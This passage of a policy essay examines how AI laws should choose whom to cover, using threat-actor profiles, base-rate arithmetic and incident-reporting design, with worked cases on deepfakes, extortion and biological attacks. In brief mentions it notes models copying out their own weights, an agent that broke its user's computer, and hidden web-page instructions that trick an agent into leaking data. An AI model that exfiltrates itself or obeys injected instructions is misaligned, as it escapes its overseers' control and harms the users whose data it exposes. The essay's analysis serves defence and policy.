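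A law that targets someone other than the offender is flawed if that party has no practical way to prevent the harm. A law that made InsightFace answer for every copy of its face-swapping model would punish the company without removing any copies. Such a law is also flawed if the offender is easy to find and best able to prevent the harm. A developer can't check every hiring decision an employer makes with its software, so a law that covered only the developer would let the employer ignore obvious mistakes.

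The best target for a law can change after it passes. A duty on three companies may work well until a fourth releases a similar model that anyone can download. Kraakman saw gatekeeper liability mostly as a supplement to punishing wrongdoers, and imposing duties on Zoom or Anthropic is no reason to stop prosecuting scammers.

### Are large companies only convenient targets?

A more cynical explanation, which is probably partly true, is that lawmakers choose large AI companies because everyone has heard of them. Visibility isn't a bad reason, since a regulator spends less on supervising companies it can easily find. But Zittrain argues that ease should be only one reason to regulate, never the overriding one. OpenAI is much easier to find than Haotian, but no duty on OpenAI would stop a face-swapping program that doesn't use its models.

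The other suspicion is regulatory capture, the charge that David Sacks made against Amodei's proposals. Large developers might welcome expensive rules because their smaller rivals couldn't afford them. Howard warned that if makers of general tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build such tools. After the Grokster decision, Zittrain similarly worried that the burden would fall on law-abiding software developers in the middle, because large companies could pay lawyers and anonymous programmers could ignore the law.

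SB 53 doesn't fit the theory of regulatory capture well, because its revenue test exempts smaller rivals from the main duties. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company just over the $500 million threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on it, while a company that earns $50 billion would spend 0.01%. That difference puts the smaller company at a disadvantage, but it is hardly enough to keep a serious competitor out of the market. Anthropic's support for the law is also weak evidence of capture, since a company may support a rule because it agrees with it or because it already does most of what the rule requires.

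The second possibility is also a form of capture, and it fits CSIS's finding that the state laws match existing industry practice. Such laws may do little harm to competitors but still give the public less protection than it thinks it has.

The charge would be much stronger against a law that required every developer to monitor users after release. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this, but an open-weight developer can't, so the rule would remove a whole class of competitors without mentioning them. Lawmakers might still decide that some models are too dangerous to publish, but they should defend that decision openly. They should also be wary of advice from both sides, because closed developers would gain customers from such a rule and a16z invests in the kind of small AI companies that could lose from it.

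## How should evidence about threat actors set a law's scope?

Whether a gatekeeper can block a harm depends partly on who is trying to cause it. An app store that removes a nudify app may stop a 14-year-old, but removing a hacking tool would barely hinder an intelligence agency. Lawmakers therefore need a description of the likely offenders before they choose whom a law should cover, and computer security analysts have been writing such descriptions for years.

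### Profiling an attacker

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that threat intelligence covers who the attackers are, how they operate, which weaknesses they exploit and what traces they leave. Analysts can use it to build threat-actor profiles, which describe a class of attackers by aim, skill, resources and access. Linwei Ding and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates both took data that wasn't theirs. Ding needed no hacking skill because Google had given him access to the files, whereas the gang had to break in. Closer checks on staff might have stopped Ding but would have done little about the gang.

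*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), ranks operations on a single scale by how capable they are of stealing a model's weights. The scale combines attackers' skill, funding, staff, infrastructure and existing access. The paper drew on interviews with 32 experts.

| Level | Type of operation | Who might run it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random |
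| 2 | Professional but opportunistic | Individual professionals, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations | The most capable states, and only rarely |

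RAND's experts then rated 38 ways of stealing weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. They considered eight of these infeasible for attackers at the first three levels but feasible for those at level 4 or 5. A company that only needs to keep out criminals can therefore skip some expensive defences.

The scale is less useful for deciding whom a law should cover. It leaves out attackers' aims, and it groups disgruntled employees with crime syndicates because the two cost about the same to defend against. A company can pay for defences against both, but a legislature may need a different law for each. Lawmakers should therefore consider attackers' aims, skill, resources and access separately.

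The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) links profiles of threat actors to legal compliance. Developers of systemic-risk models can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each risk, a developer writes scenarios, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high". The possible sources of risk include the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors.

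Developers who sign the Code must also name the attackers their security is meant to keep out, including insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code compares the latter to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These requirements set out what companies that are already covered should guard against. A legislature could use similar methods earlier, to decide which companies to cover.

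### From a harm to a list of covered actors

A drafter could work through six steps:

1. Name the harm precisely. "AI misuse" is too broad, because fraudsters and bioterrorists have little in common.
2. List who could cause it, including people who might do so by accident.
3. Estimate how likely each class is to cause it, and how severe the result would be.
4. Find the party that can block it at a reasonable cost, who may be a gatekeeper.
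5. Check that the law can reach that party. If it can't, look for the next best one.
6. Look for ways around the rule, and for harmless people it would burden.

Accidents have to be added to the list explicitly because threat actors, by definition, intend harm. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's scale to the theft of research methods and warns that employees who let secrets slip in conversation or at conferences are a major risk. The European Commission's Code addresses this by extending its definition of insider threats to include accidental leaks, as well as models that copy out their own weights.

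Some accidents involve no leak. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an agent that had access to its user's computer and made changes that left the machine unusable. They trace such incidents to the system's design, the setting it works in, and the agent's errors of understanding or judgement. A developer can usually fix the design, while a deployer may be better placed to limit what the agent can access.

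### Sexual deepfakes

Suppose the harm is a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person, made without consent. Those who could cause it include pupils with no technical skill, stalkers such as James Strahler, people who upload deepfake model variants, and companies that run nudify sites. A general image generator could also produce such an image by accident, by sexualising a photograph that the user only wanted to retouch. None of this takes a frontier model or much money. In a large country such images are almost certain to appear, and each one can seriously harm its victim.

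The parties best placed to block them are image services, sites that host model variants, and the search engines and app stores that lead people there. A regulator can reach Google and Apple even when a nudify site is abroad, but someone who runs a variant at home can still get around these rules. Makers of general picture editors are the harmless parties most at risk, so a duty to take adequate precautions, like the EU's, seems fairer than Minnesota's liability for every failure.

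A law against non-consensual intimate images should cover people who make or share them, image services of any size, and the sites and platforms that spread them. A compute threshold would not help. The European Commission's Code lists these images among examples of risks to consider, but not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, so a drafter who started from those four would probably miss this harm.

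### AI-assisted extortion

Suppose criminals use AI to break into companies, steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The following figures are invented.

| Class of attacker | Attempts a year | Success rate | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 2,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Lone professionals and small gangs | 500 | 10% | $400,000 | $20 million |
| Crime syndicates | 50 | 40% | $5 million | $100 million |

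Amateurs make 78% of the attempts, but syndicates cause 83% of the losses. A law based on the number of attempts would wrongly focus on amateurs. The scope should also cover accidents in which a company's own AI agent exposes customer data, which makes extortion easier.

Extortion is already a crime, but many of the offenders are abroad. The developer of a closed model can close attackers' accounts and refuse to help them, which matters most when few other models are as good at hacking. A duty on developers alone would leave gaps, because attackers already use open models and resold access. Companies that hold sensitive data can repair their systems and limit what their AI agents can reach. Cryptocurrency exchanges can make it harder to convert a ransom into cash.

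The law would cover developers of models with strong hacking abilities, businesses that resell access to them, companies that hold a lot of sensitive data, and exchanges. Security researchers are the harmless people most likely to suffer, because they ask models for much the same help as attackers do. A programme of approved access, like the one OpenAI runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, would spare many of them.

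### A biological attack

Suppose the harm is the release of a pathogen that could start an epidemic. A state, a terrorist group or a trained insider, as the FBI believed Bruce Ivins to be, might release it deliberately. If models can provide enough instruction, people without training might too. A well-meaning researcher could also let a modified virus escape, and the Code's definition of this risk includes accidents as well as attacks.

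Incident databases can't supply the probabilities, so estimates have to come from tests of what models can do and from experts' judgement. These estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but the harm could be so large that even a small probability might justify costly duties.

Developers can test models for dangerous biological abilities before release. If they publish the weights, this is their only chance to test in time. Laboratories can control who handles dangerous biological agents, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying. An attacker could still use a foreign open-weight model or order DNA abroad.

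The law should therefore cover frontier developers, laboratories, DNA manufacturers and makers of specialised biological models, which a compute threshold would probably miss. Biologists, such as the working scientists in Anthropic's September report, would be the easiest people to burden unfairly.

| | Sexual deepfakes | Extortion | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | Pupils, stalkers, site operators | Mainly crime syndicates | States, terrorists, trained insiders |
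| Accident to include | A generator sexualises an ordinary photograph | A company's agent exposes data | A modified virus escapes |
| Covered actors | Makers and sharers, image services, hosts, platforms, app stores | Developers of models that hack well, resellers, holders of sensitive data, exchanges | Frontier developers, makers of biological models, laboratories, DNA manufacturers |
| Main way around the law | Running a variant at home | Open models | Foreign models and suppliers |

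A company such as xAI could fall under all three laws, but each law would apply to a different product or ability. A single definition of "covered developer" would fit none of them well.

### Profiles go out of date

*Why Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that tactics once reserved for state hackers are now common among criminals. AI may further narrow the gap between the two groups. In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, the least skilled users tried nearly as many techniques as the most skilled, though it isn't clear how often they succeeded.

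Suppose a new model raises the amateurs' success rate in the extortion example to 10% and lets them attack targets worth $400,000 each. Their total rises from $1 million to $80 million, four times the small gangs' original total, even though their number and goals have not changed. A law that sensibly left them out would become seriously under-inclusive within a year.

The Code's profile of a threat actor as ten professionals with €1 million may already be dated. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network at a median cost of $168, though nobody was defending the network. RAND warns that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially, and that known attacks understate the threat because states' most advanced operations rarely become public. A profile based on detected attacks can therefore be out of date when it is written.

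Skill is probably the part of a threat actor's profile that becomes outdated fastest. The NCSC expects AI to leave attackers' goals much the same, and a better model doesn't give an outsider an employee's authorised access. Definitions based on the type of harm or on authorised access should therefore last longer than those based on expertise.

### Nationality is a poor proxy for intent

Nationality seems a poor way to set a law's scope, though reports of Chinese and Russian operations may lead lawmakers to use it. Google, in a report on cybercrime as a national security threat, describes criminal groups that work together across borders and quickly replace any group that the authorities break up. The operators in Anthropic's cases included a French advertising agency and a consultant in Bamako.

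Suppose a service has equal numbers of domestic and foreign users, and two in 10,000 foreign users are offenders, compared with one in 10,000 domestic users. Excluding all foreigners would shut out 9,998 harmless people for every two offenders, and a third of all the offenders would remain. Some of the excluded offenders would return with false details. Such a rule is also hard to apply, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when it had to switch off Fable and Mythos for everyone.

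Knowing where a company is based mainly helps lawmakers judge whether they can make it comply. It is weak evidence of what the company intends, and even weaker evidence of what its customers intend. Sanctions can still reasonably target particular organisations.

### Rare offenders among a billion users

A law could instead require companies to screen every user for signs of bad intent. Suppose a service has a billion users, and one in 10,000, or 100,000 people, is an offender. A check that catches 99% of offenders and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would correctly flag 99,000 people and wrongly flag 999,900. Only about 9% of the people it flags would be offenders.

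The same check does much better or worse depending on whom it screens.

| Users screened | Offenders | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 99,000 | 999,900 | 9% |
| 1 billion | 100 | 99 | About 1 million | 0.01% |
| 10 million who use the model for hacking tasks | 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

The second row is closer to the biological case, where offenders are extremely rare. The third assumes that all the offenders are among the 10 million people who use the model for hacking. Screening is therefore more accurate when the law requires it only for people who use a dangerous ability, rather than for every customer.

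A second check with the same error rates would reduce the 999,900 false flags in the first row to about 1,000, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first check. They probably wouldn't be, since a virologist who asks about bird flu may look suspicious to both. A flag that is right 9% of the time can justify having a person review the account, but it is a poor reason to close the account or call the police.

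### Reports that name the actor's role

Compulsory incident reports could provide better evidence about who causes harm. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts assessed 27 measures, and incident reporting combined with security information sharing was one of three that stood out. This was a survey of opinion, so it doesn't show that reporting works.

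Existing incident reports are not well designed for setting a law's scope. Under the European Commission's Code, developers report the dates of an incident, the harm and its victims, the model involved, the chain of events and the root cause. The report has no separate entry for the role of whoever caused the harm, although the chain of events may reveal it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller template, which records whether the person filing the report is a developer, deployer or user, but not whether the person responsible for the harm is. Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors of the AI Incident Database are inconsistent in filling in its optional entry for an attacker's intent.

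A reporting form could require reporters to choose from a short list of roles: developer, modifier, deployer, user, insider, outside attacker and unknown. A separate entry could record whether the harm was deliberate or accidental. Reporters should be able to choose several roles and mark each as known or estimated, as the template by Sidhu and colleagues lets them do for dates. For example, if hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into leaking someone's data, the attacker is responsible, but the developer may have filtered the agent's inputs badly and the deployer may have given it too much access. Recording roles instead of names would also protect people who have not been proven guilty.

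The EU AI Act and SB 53 also leave out many events because they mostly require reports only after harm has happened. The Code is stricter about stolen weights, which signatories must report within five days of learning about the theft. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that deployers of systemic-risk models have no duty to report under the rules for those models. They also note that neither the EU nor California requires anyone to publish the reports. Lawmakers elsewhere can therefore learn little from them.

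Publishing totals for each role would help, but the reports must also come from more people than the law currently covers. Otherwise the next version of the law will rest on evidence about the same few companies. Victims, police forces and small businesses would also need a simple way to report. Automated monitoring can't fill the gap alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

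### Review and expiry dates

Reports about a class of actor can increase without that class becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separating the harm from the number of people exposed to it. Suppose incidents involving modified models rise from 100 to 150 a year while the number of people using such models triples. Incidents per user would halve, and they would call the trend "mitigating". If use grew by only 20%, incidents per user would rise by a quarter. They would call that trend "escalating", and the case for a law covering modifiers would be stronger.

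Their own trial shows how rough the numbers can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, presumably because a few of the later entries each summarised many conversations. The method lets analysts answer "unclassifiable", and sometimes the evidence doesn't justify any other answer.

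A review doesn't change a law unless somebody acts on it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions. An expiry date would force the legislature to decide. It should come fairly soon, because the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

If the whole law expired, a deadlocked legislature could leave the public with no protection. Letting only the definition expire would be safer, with the department's latest recommendation replacing it unless legislators voted otherwise. Some would object to giving officials that power, and California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53 before it passed.

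Duties on small modifiers or deployers could lapse unless reports showed that these groups were causing harm. Before letting a duty lapse, though, legislators would have to consider whether there were few reports because the group was harmless or because the duty was preventing harm.
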